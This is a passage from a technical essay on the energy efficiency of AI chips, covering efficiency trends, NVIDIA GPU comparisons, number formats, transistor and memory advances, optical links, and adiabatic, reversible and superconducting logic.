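The dispute affects Ho and colleagues' estimate less than the gap between the two positions suggests. The model's wires are only tens of nanometres long, so at Cannell's lower figure of 10 fJ per millimetre, the midpoint efficiency falls only from 9 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. At 100 fJ per millimetre it falls to 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, still about 35 to 45 times Rubin's efficiency. If Byrnes is right and wires could use almost no energy, the efficiency only doubles, because the transistors account for half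 of the energy used.

Such short wires could hardly run on millivolts anyway, because thermal motion makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), which is 37 mV for the midpoint wire. Longer wires have more capacitance, so their voltage fluctuates less. Millivolt signals would therefore save the most energy on traffic across the chip and within the memory stacks. The model does not include this traffic.

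## Where recent gains in efficiency came from and what remains within reach

In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.6 years since the first computers. This pattern is now called Koomey's law, but the improvement had already slowed by then. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* found a doubling time of 2.6 years for the period after 2000. Efficiency grows 76-fold in a decade at the older pace and 14-fold at the newer one.

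Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, when supply voltages stopped falling. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* attributes it to CMOS approaching an energy floor. Koomey's explanation fits the dates better, because the energy used per operation has fallen greatly since the slowdown began.

### The measured record

Supercomputers provide the longest recent record of energy efficiency, because their owners measure power while the machine solves a standard problem. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Their sample contained 9,682 machines, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024).

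The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by measured FLOP/J. Its best entry rose from 4.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/J in late 2013 to 65.4 × 10⁹ in 2023 (*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025)), but only another 12%, to 73.3 × 10⁹, by June 2026 (TOP500 (2026)). The top three machines on the June 2026 list all use a chip from the H100's generation.

Newer GPUs don't help because the standard problem uses 64-bit numbers, which NVIDIA has largely abandoned. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 33 teraFLOP/s in that format. At 1,800 to 2,300 W, that is 14 to 18 × 10⁹ FLOP/J, about a quarter of what the leading machine achieves.

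The usual figure for AI chips is a 40% gain in energy efficiency each year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compares leading chips and gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but puts the doubling time at 2.7 years, which would mean a gain of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles in 2.1 years.

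Data on NVIDIA's main chips suggest where both could come from. The table shows each chip's dense FP16 throughput divided by NVIDIA's power rating for it. The throughput figures for the older chips come from Epoch AI's hardware data.

| Chip | Year | FP16, PFLOP/s | Rated power | FP16, 10¹² FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.019 | 300 W | 0.06 |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.12 | 300 W | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | 400 W | 0.8 |
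| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 700 W | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | 1,000 W | 2.25 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 |

Efficiency rose most, more than sixfold in a year, when the V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. From the V100 to the B200, efficiency doubled every 2.7 years. Including the jump to tensor cores makes the trend look faster. With Rubin included, the doubling time since the V100 rises to about four years, so the 40% figure no longer holds for FP16 on NVIDIA's chips.

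### From the H100 to Rubin

In FP16, Rubin does 1.2 to 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, depending on which of its two power settings is used in the calculation. This is a gain of 5 to 12% a year. The earlier B200 already did 1.6 times as many as the H100, or about 1.5 times as many in its faster version, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* lists at 1,200 W.

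These ratios use rated power, which is a cap whichever power setting is chosen. A chip doing FP16 arithmetic may draw less than its cap because the circuits for shorter formats sit idle, so Rubin's true FP16 efficiency could be higher than the table shows.

The efficiency of whole servers has improved more than that of the chips inside them. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, of which the GPUs account for 55%. In the 24 kW Rubin server described earlier, the eight GPUs draw 2,300 W each and account for 77%. Their share is larger because liquid cooling has removed the fans and the power draw of the other parts has grown more slowly than that of the GPUs. The Rubin server performs about 1.7 times as many FP16 operations per joule as the H100 server.

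To see what the engineers changed, it helps to split efficiency into two factors:

**FLOP/J = (FLOPs per transistor per cycle) ÷ (energy per transistor per cycle)**

The H100 uses 700 W to run 80 billion transistors at 1.83 GHz, or 4.8 aJ per transistor per cycle. Rubin has 336 billion transistors running at 2.38 GHz and uses 2.9 aJ at 2,300 W, or 2.3 aJ at 1,800 W if the clock speed stays the same. Energy per transistor per cycle has fallen by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 over four years, while NVIDIA moved from a 4 nm-class process to a 3 nm one. The logic alone has probably improved more, since Rubin's total also includes power for much faster memory.

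In FP16, however, Rubin performs 26% fewer operations per transistor per cycle than the H100. NVIDIA used many of the additional transistors for other purposes, including arithmetic units that are wider only for FP8 and FP4. In FP8, Rubin does 1.6 times as much work per transistor per cycle as the H100.

| Comparison, H100 to Rubin | At 2,300 W | At 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.2× | 1.6× |
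| FP8 on both | 2.7× | 3.4× |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 5.4× | 6.9× |
| FP16 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 11× | 14× |

How much of the 11- to 14-fold gain in the last row comes from shorter numbers depends on the format used to measure the chip's improvement. Measured in FP16, the chip improved 1.2- to 1.6-fold, and the remaining factor of 8.75 is the ratio between Rubin's FP4 and FP16 speeds. Measured in FP8, the chip improved 2.7- to 3.4-fold, and halving the length of the numbers twice contributed the remaining factor of four. FP8 is the better measure of what two generations of engineering achieved, because NVIDIA was trying to improve FP8 performance, but a developer who needs 16-bit numbers gets only the smaller gain. By either measure, most of the total gain comes from shorter formats or from circuits built specially for them.

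NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises up to 20 times the H100 generation's performance per watt on one language model for the GB300, the late-2025 version of Blackwell. The GB300 does about 15 PFLOP/s in dense FP4 at up to 1,400 W, which is 3.8 times the H100's FP8 efficiency. The remaining factor of about five has to come from keeping the arithmetic units busier, through faster links among 72 GPUs and better software.

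Early tests of Rubin show a similar pattern. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave with their own measurements of the GB300. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at 200. Its peak FP4 efficiency is only 1.4 to 1.8 times higher, but its memory is 2.8 times faster, and generating text for few users at a time depends mostly on memory speed. The tenfold gain NVIDIA prefers to quote comes from comparing Rubin with an older Blackwell rack running 2025 software.

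### How short numbers can get

Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" below 4 bits. For the arithmetic this is nearly right.

Models lose less accuracy at 4 bits than many engineers expected. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of its matrix multiplications in NVFP4. It scored 62.6% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the same as a version trained in FP8. The researchers had to keep some layers in 16 bits, and they had to round numbers up or down at random so that small adjustments did not always vanish. The same year, Microsoft researchers built a model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and found that it performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. But it had only 2 billion parameters, while the largest models have trillions, and the numbers that the weights multiply still took 8 bits.

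Even if large models could work with such weights, the saving in arithmetic would be small. In the simple circuit used above for the Landauer limit, an FP4 multiplier takes 8 gates, and adding its product to a 32-bit running total takes at least 160. Removing the multiplier would therefore save about 5% of the gates. Real tensor cores would save a larger share because they first add several products in narrower adders, but the final total has to stay wide or small products are lost to rounding.

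Memory traffic can still shrink. Rubin has a mode, described by Ibarra and colleagues, that stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. The tensor core looks up each value when needed and multiplies in FP8. Each block of 512 weights has its own table of 8-bit entries, which adds 0.125 bits per weight. The total is 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4 including its scaling factors, so the chip reads 31% fewer bits for the same number of weights.

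This mode reduces memory traffic but slows arithmetic, since Rubin does FP8 operations at half the speed of FP4. That is worthwhile when the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights. The effect on accuracy is uncertain, because one table serves 512 weights, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale every 16. Weights with three possible values would need only about 1.6 bits each, just over a third of what NVFP4 uses, and no format can go below one bit per weight. Shorter formats can therefore halve memory traffic perhaps once more before this source of gains runs out.

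### Smaller and reshaped transistors

Names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" are labels for manufacturing generations and no longer give the size of any part of the transistor. The main change at 2 nm is the move from FinFETs to nanosheet transistors. A FinFET's gate covers only three sides of the fin that carries the current. In a nanosheet transistor, current flows through thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This lets the gate shut off the current more completely, so the transistor can run at a lower voltage without leaking more.

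TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, says its 2 nm process uses 25 to 30% less power than its 3 nm process at the same speed. Designers can instead get 10 to 15% more speed at the same power, but they can't get both gains in full. TSMC gives the same ranges for its next major generation, A14, compared with 2 nm, and plans to start making it in 2028. If both sets of figures hold, logic made with A14 would use 1.8 to 2 times less energy than logic made at 3 nm. That is close to the fall in energy per transistor between the H100 and Rubin, so TSMC's plans would continue the recent pace.

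These figures apply to logic. On-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking, and a new transistor does little to improve the wires that connect one chip to the next.

A second change is that manufacturers are moving the power lines to the back of the silicon. In an ordinary chip, these thick lines run from the top of the wiring down through every layer to the transistors, taking up nearly a fifth of the area available for signals, according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2024). To put them on the back, the manufacturer has to flip the wafer and polish it before building the lines. The lines can then be shorter and thicker, which wastes less energy, and the signal wires have more room. In Intel's 2023 tests, the change made transistors 6% faster and circuits 10% denser without shrinking any parts. TSMC claims that chips made with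 its first process of this kind use 15 to 20% less power than those made with its best 2 nm process without back-side power lines.

### Lower voltage and slower clocks

Operators can make the chips they already own more efficient immediately by running them more slowly at a lower voltage, but speed can fall by a larger factor than energy use. Going from the highest to the lowest voltage on Dally's 5 nm test chip cuts the switching energy per operation by a factor of 5.2 and the clock rate by a factor of 11.6.

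Commercial chips stay in a much narrower range. Rubin's higher setting uses 20% more rack power. If it gives 10% more speed (an assumption), the lower setting does 9% more computing per joule but 9% less per GPU. At the costs given earlier, $3.57 an hour in total with 25 cents for electricity, each operation costs about 9% more at the lower setting, because the operator saves only a few cents on electricity and spreads the hardware cost over less work.

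Many operators still prefer the lower setting because they can buy more GPUs but cannot get more electricity, and it lets a site with a fixed supply do more work in total. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI laboratories already run their GPUs below full power for this reason. Operators can also fit in more GPUs by smoothing out power peaks, which lets them use capacity they would otherwise hold in reserve. According to NVIDIA figures reported by ServeTheHome, smoothing lowers peak power during training by 13%. It does not by itself reduce the energy used per operation.

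Competition, however, encourages chipmakers to raise power limits. Tom's Hardware suggests that NVIDIA raised Rubin's power rating to stay clearly ahead of AMD's rival MI455X, which analysts expected to draw about 1.7 kW. A higher power limit also lets NVIDIA sell chips that need extra voltage to reach their rated speed.

### Specialised circuits

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to prepare each operation by fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-add. Tensor cores start a block of multiply-adds with one instruction, which reduces the overhead to 16 to 22%.

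Epoch AI's data show the benefit within a single chip. The V100 does 3.1 × 10¹³ FP16 operations per second in its ordinary circuits and 12 × 10¹³ in its tensor cores, nearly four times as many. On the H100, the tensor cores do more than seven times as many as the ordinary circuits. NVIDIA made this change in 2017, and it can only be made once. Overhead is now down to about a fifth, so removing the rest would make matrix multiplication only about 1.2 times as efficient.

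More specialised chips can still be somewhat more efficient. Epoch AI's 2024 comparison found that MTIA, a chip that Meta designed for its own services, reached up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16, 1.5 times the H100's efficiency. It had less than a fifth of the H100's speed, so replacing one H100 would take more than five MTIA chips.

Designers are also using different chips for the two stages of running a language model. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but leaves fast memory underused, while writing the answer needs fast memory but leaves the arithmetic units underused. NVIDIA therefore planned a separate chip for prompts, Rubin CPX, with cheaper memory. Chu and colleagues report that by February 2026 NVIDIA was considering versions with high-bandwidth memory, because the price of ordinary memory had risen so much. For writing answers, NVIDIA offers racks of Groq chips, which keep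 numbers in memory on the processor itself. NVIDIA projects that adding them to Rubin racks will increase throughput per megawatt up to 35-fold for models with a trillion parameters. This projection is for favourable cases, and the gain depends on avoiding trips to distant memory, which the arithmetic units alone could not make up for. On-chip memory also takes far more silicon per bit, so a large model needs many such chips.

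### Stacking memory and logic

Designers are moving processors and memory closer together so that data has less distance to travel. Stacking dies allows about 10,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with 25 when they sit side by side, and The Economist puts the energy used per bit at less than 1% of that for side-by-side dies. AMD's MI300X already stacks eight computing dies on four larger ones. Ibarra and colleagues expect NVIDIA's Feynman, which follows Rubin, to use similar stacking.

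The saving for a whole chip is much smaller than a hundredfold. In the HBM3E breakdown cited earlier, the interface to the processor takes only 7% of the energy needed to read a bit, so even an interface that used no energy would save little. To save more, engineers also have to shorten the paths inside the memory, as in the *RPU* proposal, and accept a smaller capacity.

At full speed, memory accounts for roughly half of Rubin's power, so even memory that used no energy would at most about double the chip's efficiency. Subhasish Mitra of Stanford believes that a single chip built from many alternating layers of logic and memory could be up to a thousand times as efficient. For energy use alone to fall that much, the parts that stacking improves would have to account for at least 99.9% of it now. Some programs that fetch scattered data might come closer to that share, but matrix multiplication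 on a GPU is far below it.

Such a chip is also hard to build. Making conventional silicon transistors requires temperatures above 1,000 °C, which would destroy the metal wiring in the layers below, so everything above the first layer has to be made below 400 °C. Mitra's group has built a version with carbon nanotube transistors, using the coarse 90 nm technology of about 20 years ago. Stacking finished dies avoids the temperature problem, but the manufacturer has to test every die first, since one bad layer can ruin the stack.

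### Why heat limits the height of a stack

Doubling the length, width and height of a block of circuits gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. If the circuits produce as much heat per unit of volume as before, twice as much heat has to leave through each square millimetre of surface.

A stack cooled from the top shows the problem more exactly. Suppose each of n layers gives off heat q per square millimetre, and each boundary between layers has thermal resistance R. The bottom layer's heat crosses the first boundary, the heat of two layers crosses the second, and so on up to n − 1 layers at the last. Adding up the temperature steps gives

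ΔT = q × R × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The bottom layer's excess temperature grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Rubin gives off up to 1.4 W per square millimetre of processor die, including the heat from its memory, so 1 W per square millimetre is a reasonable value for a layer of busy logic. If we assume that the thermal resistance between adjacent layers is 5 °C per watt for a square millimetre, the bottom layer is 5 °C hotter than the top in a stack of two, 30 °C hotter in a stack of four and 140 °C hotter in a stack of eight. The bottom layer of the eight-layer stack would be far too hot to work, and the cooler would have to remove 8 W from every square millimetre.

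Designers put the hottest layers next to the cooler, with the memory below them, which helps when only one or two layers do most of the computing. Channels of liquid between the layers would help more, but they would take up space and lengthen the vertical connections, whose short length made stacking attractive.

The remaining option is to run each layer at a lower voltage. Twelve layers of Dally's test chip at its lowest voltage would do as much work as one at its highest, using about a fifth of the switching energy. Stacking suits low voltage well because slower circuits need extra silicon and stacking makes room for it, but the combination becomes attractive only if silicon gets much cheaper relative to electricity.

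### Optical links between chips

An electrical signal in a copper cable weakens quickly with distance, especially at high data rates, and sending a stronger signal to compensate takes more power. Light in a fibre loses very little over the same distance. An optical link uses a laser, a modulator that imprints the data on the light, and a detector at the far end. Converting between electrical signals and light takes most of the energy, and within a building the length of the fibre hardly affects the total.

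Data centres already connect racks this way, with the converters in plugs at the edge of each machine. Sending the electrical signal from the processor to the plug takes a lot of power, and putting the converter in the same package as the chip removes most of that path. Ayar Labs, a start-up that makes such converters, claims eight times better power efficiency and up to ten times the bandwidth between chips. NVIDIA claims about 3.5 times lower power for its network switches with built-in optics. Chu and colleagues nevertheless expect the version with ordinary plugs to sell better, and NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs within a Rubin rack with copper.

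The direct saving is modest, because links between chips use a fairly small part of the power. NVIDIA's product page lists 3 terabytes per second for Rubin's links to other GPUs, or 24 × 10¹² bits per second. At 5 pJ per bit, the middle of the range given earlier, the links draw 120 W. An eightfold cut in energy per bit would save 105 W, about 5% of the chip's power.

The longer reach of optical links may matter more than the energy they save. Copper at these speeds works over only a metre or two, so a group of closely linked GPUs has to fit in one rack. With optical links, the group could spread over many racks, and designers would not have to pack so much heat into each one. However, optical links cost more, add delay by converting signals between electrical and optical form, and rely on lasers, which fail more often than copper wires.

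### What the gains could add up to

These savings apply to different parts of the power budget, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. If a Rubin GPU reading memory at full speed uses half its power on memory and half on logic, two more manufacturing generations would divide the logic's energy by about 1.9, and memory with shorter paths, as in the *RPU* proposal, would divide the memory's energy by 2.4. Together, these changes would make the chip 2.1 times as efficient. Shrinking everything it reads from 4.5 to 3.125 bits per number would raise the gain to 2.5-fold, and running at the lower power setting would raise it to about 2.7-fold.

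If chips with all of these changes arrive in 2030, efficiency will have improved by 28% a year, slower than Epoch AI's 40% and close to the pace between the V100 and the B200. The total gain would be a small part of the roughly 200-fold improvement that remains before the estimated ceiling for CMOS. The calculation could be too pessimistic because it leaves out new designs that reuse data better, or too optimistic because it assumes that memory makers will accept much smaller capacity and that models will keep their accuracy with 3-bit numbers.

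AMD is counting on a 20-fold gain in rack-level efficiency by 2030, according to Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy*. AMD measures this from 2024, so it would have to gain about 65% a year. Transistors and memory cannot provide that much on the schedules above, so most of it would have to come from shorter number formats and from keeping the hardware busier.

Data centres can also save power outside the GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%, with the rest going to other processors, networking, power conversion and cooling. Eliminating all of that other use would make the site 2.5 times as efficient. NVIDIA's newest racks need less power for cooling because they can be cooled with water at 45 °C. Outside air can cool water to that temperature in most climates, so a site designed for these racks can often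 do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that older data centres need.

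## Hardware that recovers energy or computes in other ways

The improvements described so far reduce the energy stored on a chip's wires and gates, but CMOS circuits still turn all of that energy into heat when they switch. Adiabatic circuits return most of it to the power supply. They use the same silicon transistors but could in principle exceed the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary CMOS. Superconducting, analog and noise-based machines differ more from today's chips.

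### Charging a wire slowly

An ordinary gate connects an uncharged wire to the full supply voltage, so it loses ½CV² as heat regardless of the transistor's resistance. In adiabatic switching, the supply starts at zero and rises gradually, so the wire's voltage follows it closely and the voltage across the transistor stays small.

If the supply rises steadily from 0 to V over a time T, a wire with capacitance C draws a constant current I = CV/T. A current I through a resistance R gives off heat at a rate of I²R, so the loss over the whole ramp is

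E = I² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

This is 2RC/T times the ordinary loss of ½CV², where RC is the circuit's response time. The formula holds only when T is much longer than RC. With RC = 10 ps and a ramp of T = 1 ns, the loss is 2 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 2% of the usual amount. Lowering the supply voltage just as slowly takes the charge back out of the wire, with the same small loss.

Longer ramps do not save energy indefinitely, because transistors leak the whole time. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the energy as a sum of three terms:

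E(T) ≈ (RC/T) × CV² + fixed loss + leakage power × T

If leakage in the example above wastes 0.2% of ½CV² every nanosecond, the best ramp lasts 3.2 ns, and the first and last terms together come to 1.3%. The fixed loss arises when a transistor stops conducting before the wire is empty, leaving some charge behind. In two of the eight kinds of adiabatic gate that Thornton describes, this wastes about 10% of the stored energy, no matter how slow the ramp is.

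### Why the logic has to be reversible

In a circuit that recovers energy, a transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it or turn off while it carries current (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026, *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16 nm FinFET*). Breaking either condition wastes energy, and ramping the voltage more slowly does not reduce that loss.

The first condition makes it hard to clear a wire. If the wire is at V, the circuit has to connect it to a supply also at V and then lower both together. But if the wire is at 0, connecting it to that supply causes the sudden rush of charge that the design is meant to avoid. The circuit therefore needs other signals that still determine the wire's value. Once it discards those signals, it can no longer recover the charge.

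According to Thornton, erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit dissipates a full CV² of energy. In a typical 45 nm design, that is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per switch, about 720,000 times the Landauer limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, is therefore worth using long before chips approach that limit.

The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, takes three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, the Toffoli gate keeps a and b, so applying it again returns c to 0.

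Longer calculations leave intermediate results behind, and the circuit has to clear these without erasing them. Suppose it computes a AND b AND d, using a scratch bit s and a result bit r that both start at 0.

| Step | s | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip s if a and b are both 1 | a AND b | 0 |
| 2. Flip r if s and d are both 1 | a AND b | a AND b AND d |
| 3. Repeat step 1 | 0 | a AND b AND d |

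The third step "uncomputes" s, which leaves it ready for the next calculation. The circuit uses three gates where an ordinary one would use two.

A machine can treat a whole program the same way by running it forwards, copying the answer and running everything backwards. This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold every intermediate result. In 1989 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to save memory by clearing results early and recomputing them when needed. In the simplest version, a chain of 1,024 steps needs room for only 11 results at a time, but the machine must carry out 59,049 steps instead of about 2,000.

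Matrix multiplication requires less uncomputing than most programs. Adding a product to a running total is already reversible, because subtracting the same product restores the old total. But the multiplier's intermediate results must still be uncomputed, and floating-point rounding permanently discards digits.

### Slower circuits, and more of them

When ramp losses dominate, halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation. Each chip draws a quarter of the power, so two half-speed chips do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising use for reversible computing because AI programs divide easily among many processors.

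At today's prices, slowing an adiabatic chip to save energy would cost more than it saved. A Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour by the estimate given earlier, of which about 25 cents is electricity and the other $3.32 is mostly hardware. If an adiabatic chip had the same costs, running it at half speed would double the time needed for the same work and halve the electricity used. An hour's work at full speed would then cost 2 × $3.32 + $0.125, or $6.77. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because part of the $3.32 pays for cooling and power equipment that a slower chip would not need. Still, slowing down saves money only when electricity costs more than the hardware does.

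Slower chips are also easier to stack. By the formula for stacks given earlier, the bottom of four ordinary logic layers, each giving off 1 W per square millimetre, is 30 °C hotter than the top. Four adiabatic layers that gave off the same heat at full speed would each give off a quarter as much at half speed, so the bottom would be 7.5 °C hotter than the top. The stack would do twice the work of a single full-speed layer and give off the same total heat. According to Quanta Magazine, packing chips closer together also saves materials and shortens the time needed to move data between them.

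### Vaire's test chip

The London start-up Vaire Computing has built a chip, Ice River, that combines reversible logic with a power supply that recovers energy. The supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. Michael Frank, who wrote *Physical Limits of Computing* and now works at Vaire, says that earlier chips had only one of these two parts, and that neither alone can reuse a meaningful amount of energy. In August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

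Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip uses a 22 nm CMOS process and handles data at 500 MHz. Its "energy-recovery factor", the energy a conventional square-wave driver would use divided by the energy the resonator used, was 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The adder therefore needed 1 ÷ 1.41, or 71%, of the conventional energy, and the capacitors needed 56%. The article is a rewrite of an EE Times report and contains errors (one heading gives 1.77 as "177 fold"), but its adder result agrees with the 30% saving reported by Science News.

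Both factors fell short of the factor of 2 (a 50% saving) that Vaire's simulations had predicted, according to Clarke in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. The adder's lower factor is more informative because capacitors only store charge.

Even the adder was not compared with the best ordinary design. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told Clarke that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized". A conventional adder designed for low energy might use less than the square-wave baseline. The published results do not cover a multiplier or a memory, which AI chips need most. A saving of about 30% is also roughly what TSMC claims for a single manufacturing generation, and Ice River's 22 nm process is several generations old.

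A thousandfold saving would require a much slower chip, because 2RC/T would have to fall to 1/1,000, which takes a ramp 2,000 times as long as RC. With the RC of 10 ps used above, the ramp would last 20 ns. A clock cycle with four such phases would last 80 ns, giving a clock speed of 12.5 MHz. It would then take about 190 copies of a circuit to match one running at Rubin's clock speed, or 19 copies if the transistors had an RC of 1 ps. All the other losses would also have to stay well below one part in 1,000.

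Before the August test, Vaire was already working on a second chip with better logic, meant to compete with ordinary designs on power, speed and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire's website lists press coverage up to September 2026 but no results from a second chip.

### Losses in the gates

Engineers have made adiabatic test chips since the 1990s. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that built them, none of which led to a commercial product, although many of the chips worked as expected. The predicted savings were often large. For example, Hänninen, Snider and Lent calculated a tenfold reduction in switching energy with a 32 nm transistor model.

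Łukowski and colleagues simulated adiabatic gates in TSMC's 16 nm FinFET process. Each gate outputs both a result and its opposite, and draws its power from a clock signal that rises, holds, falls and stays low. Successive gates use clocks a quarter of a cycle apart, so a gate's inputs are steady while its output rises. The table shows the largest energy saving over ordinary CMOS in each case.

| Circuit | Largest saving | Clock |
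|---|---|---|
| Copy or invert one bit | 5.2× | 100 MHz |
| AND gate | 3.7× | 100 MHz |
| XOR gate (1 if the inputs differ) | 3.6× | 100 MHz |
| Multiplier for 2-bit numbers | 4.9× | 100 MHz |
| Comparator for 4-bit numbers | 2.1× | 500 MHz |

At 100 MHz each ramp lasts about 2.5 ns, long enough for ramp losses to be very small, so other losses must limit the saving to about fivefold. Several appear in the simulations. When the clock rises, both outputs begin to charge before the gate settles on one of them, and the charge on the wrong output drains to ground. When the clock falls, the transistor that returns the charge switches off too early and leaves some of it behind. More complicated gates also trap charge between their transistors.

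The comparison favors the adiabatic gates because it assumes that the ordinary gates switch in every cycle. An adiabatic gate charges one of its two outputs every cycle, even if the result hasn't changed, while a CMOS gate uses almost no energy when nothing changes. With random data, a signal changes in half of all cycles, which would reduce the best saving from a factor of 5.2 to about 2.6. In a typical chip, only about 10% of the transistors switch in each cycle, and at that rate the adiabatic gate would use roughly twice as much energy as the ordinary one. Energy recovery therefore suits arithmetic units that are always busy. Thornton likewise expects designers to use it for repetitive calculations and to keep conventional logic for the control circuits.

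### Losses in the power supply

A resonant supply has losses of its own. Łukowski and colleagues also ran their gates from a simulated 3 GHz oscillator instead of an ideal supply. The oscillator's imperfect waveform had little effect on the gates' energy use, which stayed within 2% of its value with a perfect sine wave for the simplest gate and within 10% for the AND and XOR gates.

But these figures leave out the oscillator's own power use, which is 1.3 milliwatts at 0.9 volts with no gates attached. The oscillator can drive about 1,000 gates before its timing slips badly. At the most favourable combination of energy and speed in the simulations, the simplest gate uses about 10⁻¹⁶ J per cycle, so 1,000 of them would use roughly 0.3 milliwatts at 3 GHz, or 1.6 milliwatts with the oscillator included. A thousand ordinary gates would use about the same, even if the adiabatic gates achieved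 their best saving, a factor of 5.2, which they would not at this speed. Łukowski and colleagues suggest, as a next step, a better supply that uses the gates' own capacitance to store the oscillating energy.

The inductor is a more basic problem. The resonator needs one to hold the energy while the wires are discharged, and almost all the energy passes through it in every cycle. An inductor's quality factor, Q, is higher when less of that energy turns into heat. DeBenedictis modelled a 100 W chip with an area of 1 cm² and a 1 GHz clock, with copper inductors in layers above the logic. Inductors that zigzag across the chip had a Q of about 6, and spirals about 13. In this model, energy recovery can improve efficiency by at most a factor of Q, even if the logic loses no energy.

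DeBenedictis proposes kinetic inductors, which are made of superconductors and store energy in the motion of electrons. They have almost no resistance, and they can sit close together because they do not depend on magnetic fields that spread into their neighbours. In an example simulation, the supply and the logic together lost about a thirtieth of the energy that entered the circuit.

These inductors work only when cold. At 4 K, even an ideal refrigerator uses 74 J to remove each joule of heat, so a chip with a thirtieth of the usual losses would need 2.5 times as much total energy as an ordinary chip at room temperature. DeBenedictis assumes that the cold transistors could run at 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt, which would cut the energy by another factor of 6.25. The total would then be 40% of the ordinary chip's energy with an ideal refrigerator, but twice the ordinary chip's energy with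 a refrigerator that needed five times the ideal work. Some superconductors work at 77 K, where cooling takes far less energy. Even without the lower voltage, a chip at that temperature with a thirtieth of the usual losses would use about an eighth of the ordinary chip's energy with the ideal refrigerator and about half with the less efficient one.

Each layer of superconducting inductors can also handle only limited power. One or two layers would be enough for the chips that control quantum computers, which already sit in a refrigerator. DeBenedictis sees these chips as a likely first use. Converting NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

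### Converting ordinary designs

Most designers still lay out adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's program, RENESIS, takes the description of an ordinary circuit and produces a reversible adiabatic version. It adds up the capacitance the circuit must charge each cycle and looks for changes that reduce it. It keeps a change only if the new circuit gives the same results, improves at least one of two design metrics and worsens neither.

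The circuit with the fewest gates does not always use the least energy. In the gates that the program RENESIS targets, a signal has to charge a small capacitance every time it controls a switch, so a version with more gates can use less energy if it uses its signals fewer times. The program's optional optimisation steps reduced energy use in 15 of 19 circuits that had played no part in its development. The median saving across all 19 was 9% relative to the program's default version. Thornton's figure is not a saving over ordinary CMOS, and it excludes losses in the power supply.

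The losses in the supply, the ramps and the erased bits add up. Roughly,

**share of energy lost ≈ 1/Q + 2RC/T + share of bits erased**

With the spiral inductor's Q of 13, the 2% ramp loss from the first example and a circuit that erases 5% of its bits (an assumed figure), the total loss is about 15%, which limits the gain to roughly sevenfold. Infinitely slow ramps would raise the gain only to eightfold. Large gains therefore depend on better inductors and on logic that erases almost nothing.

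### Superconducting logic

Some metals, called superconductors, lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. A ring of such a metal can carry a current indefinitely, and the current's direction can represent a 0 or a 1. Circuits switch these currents with Josephson junctions, made of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier.

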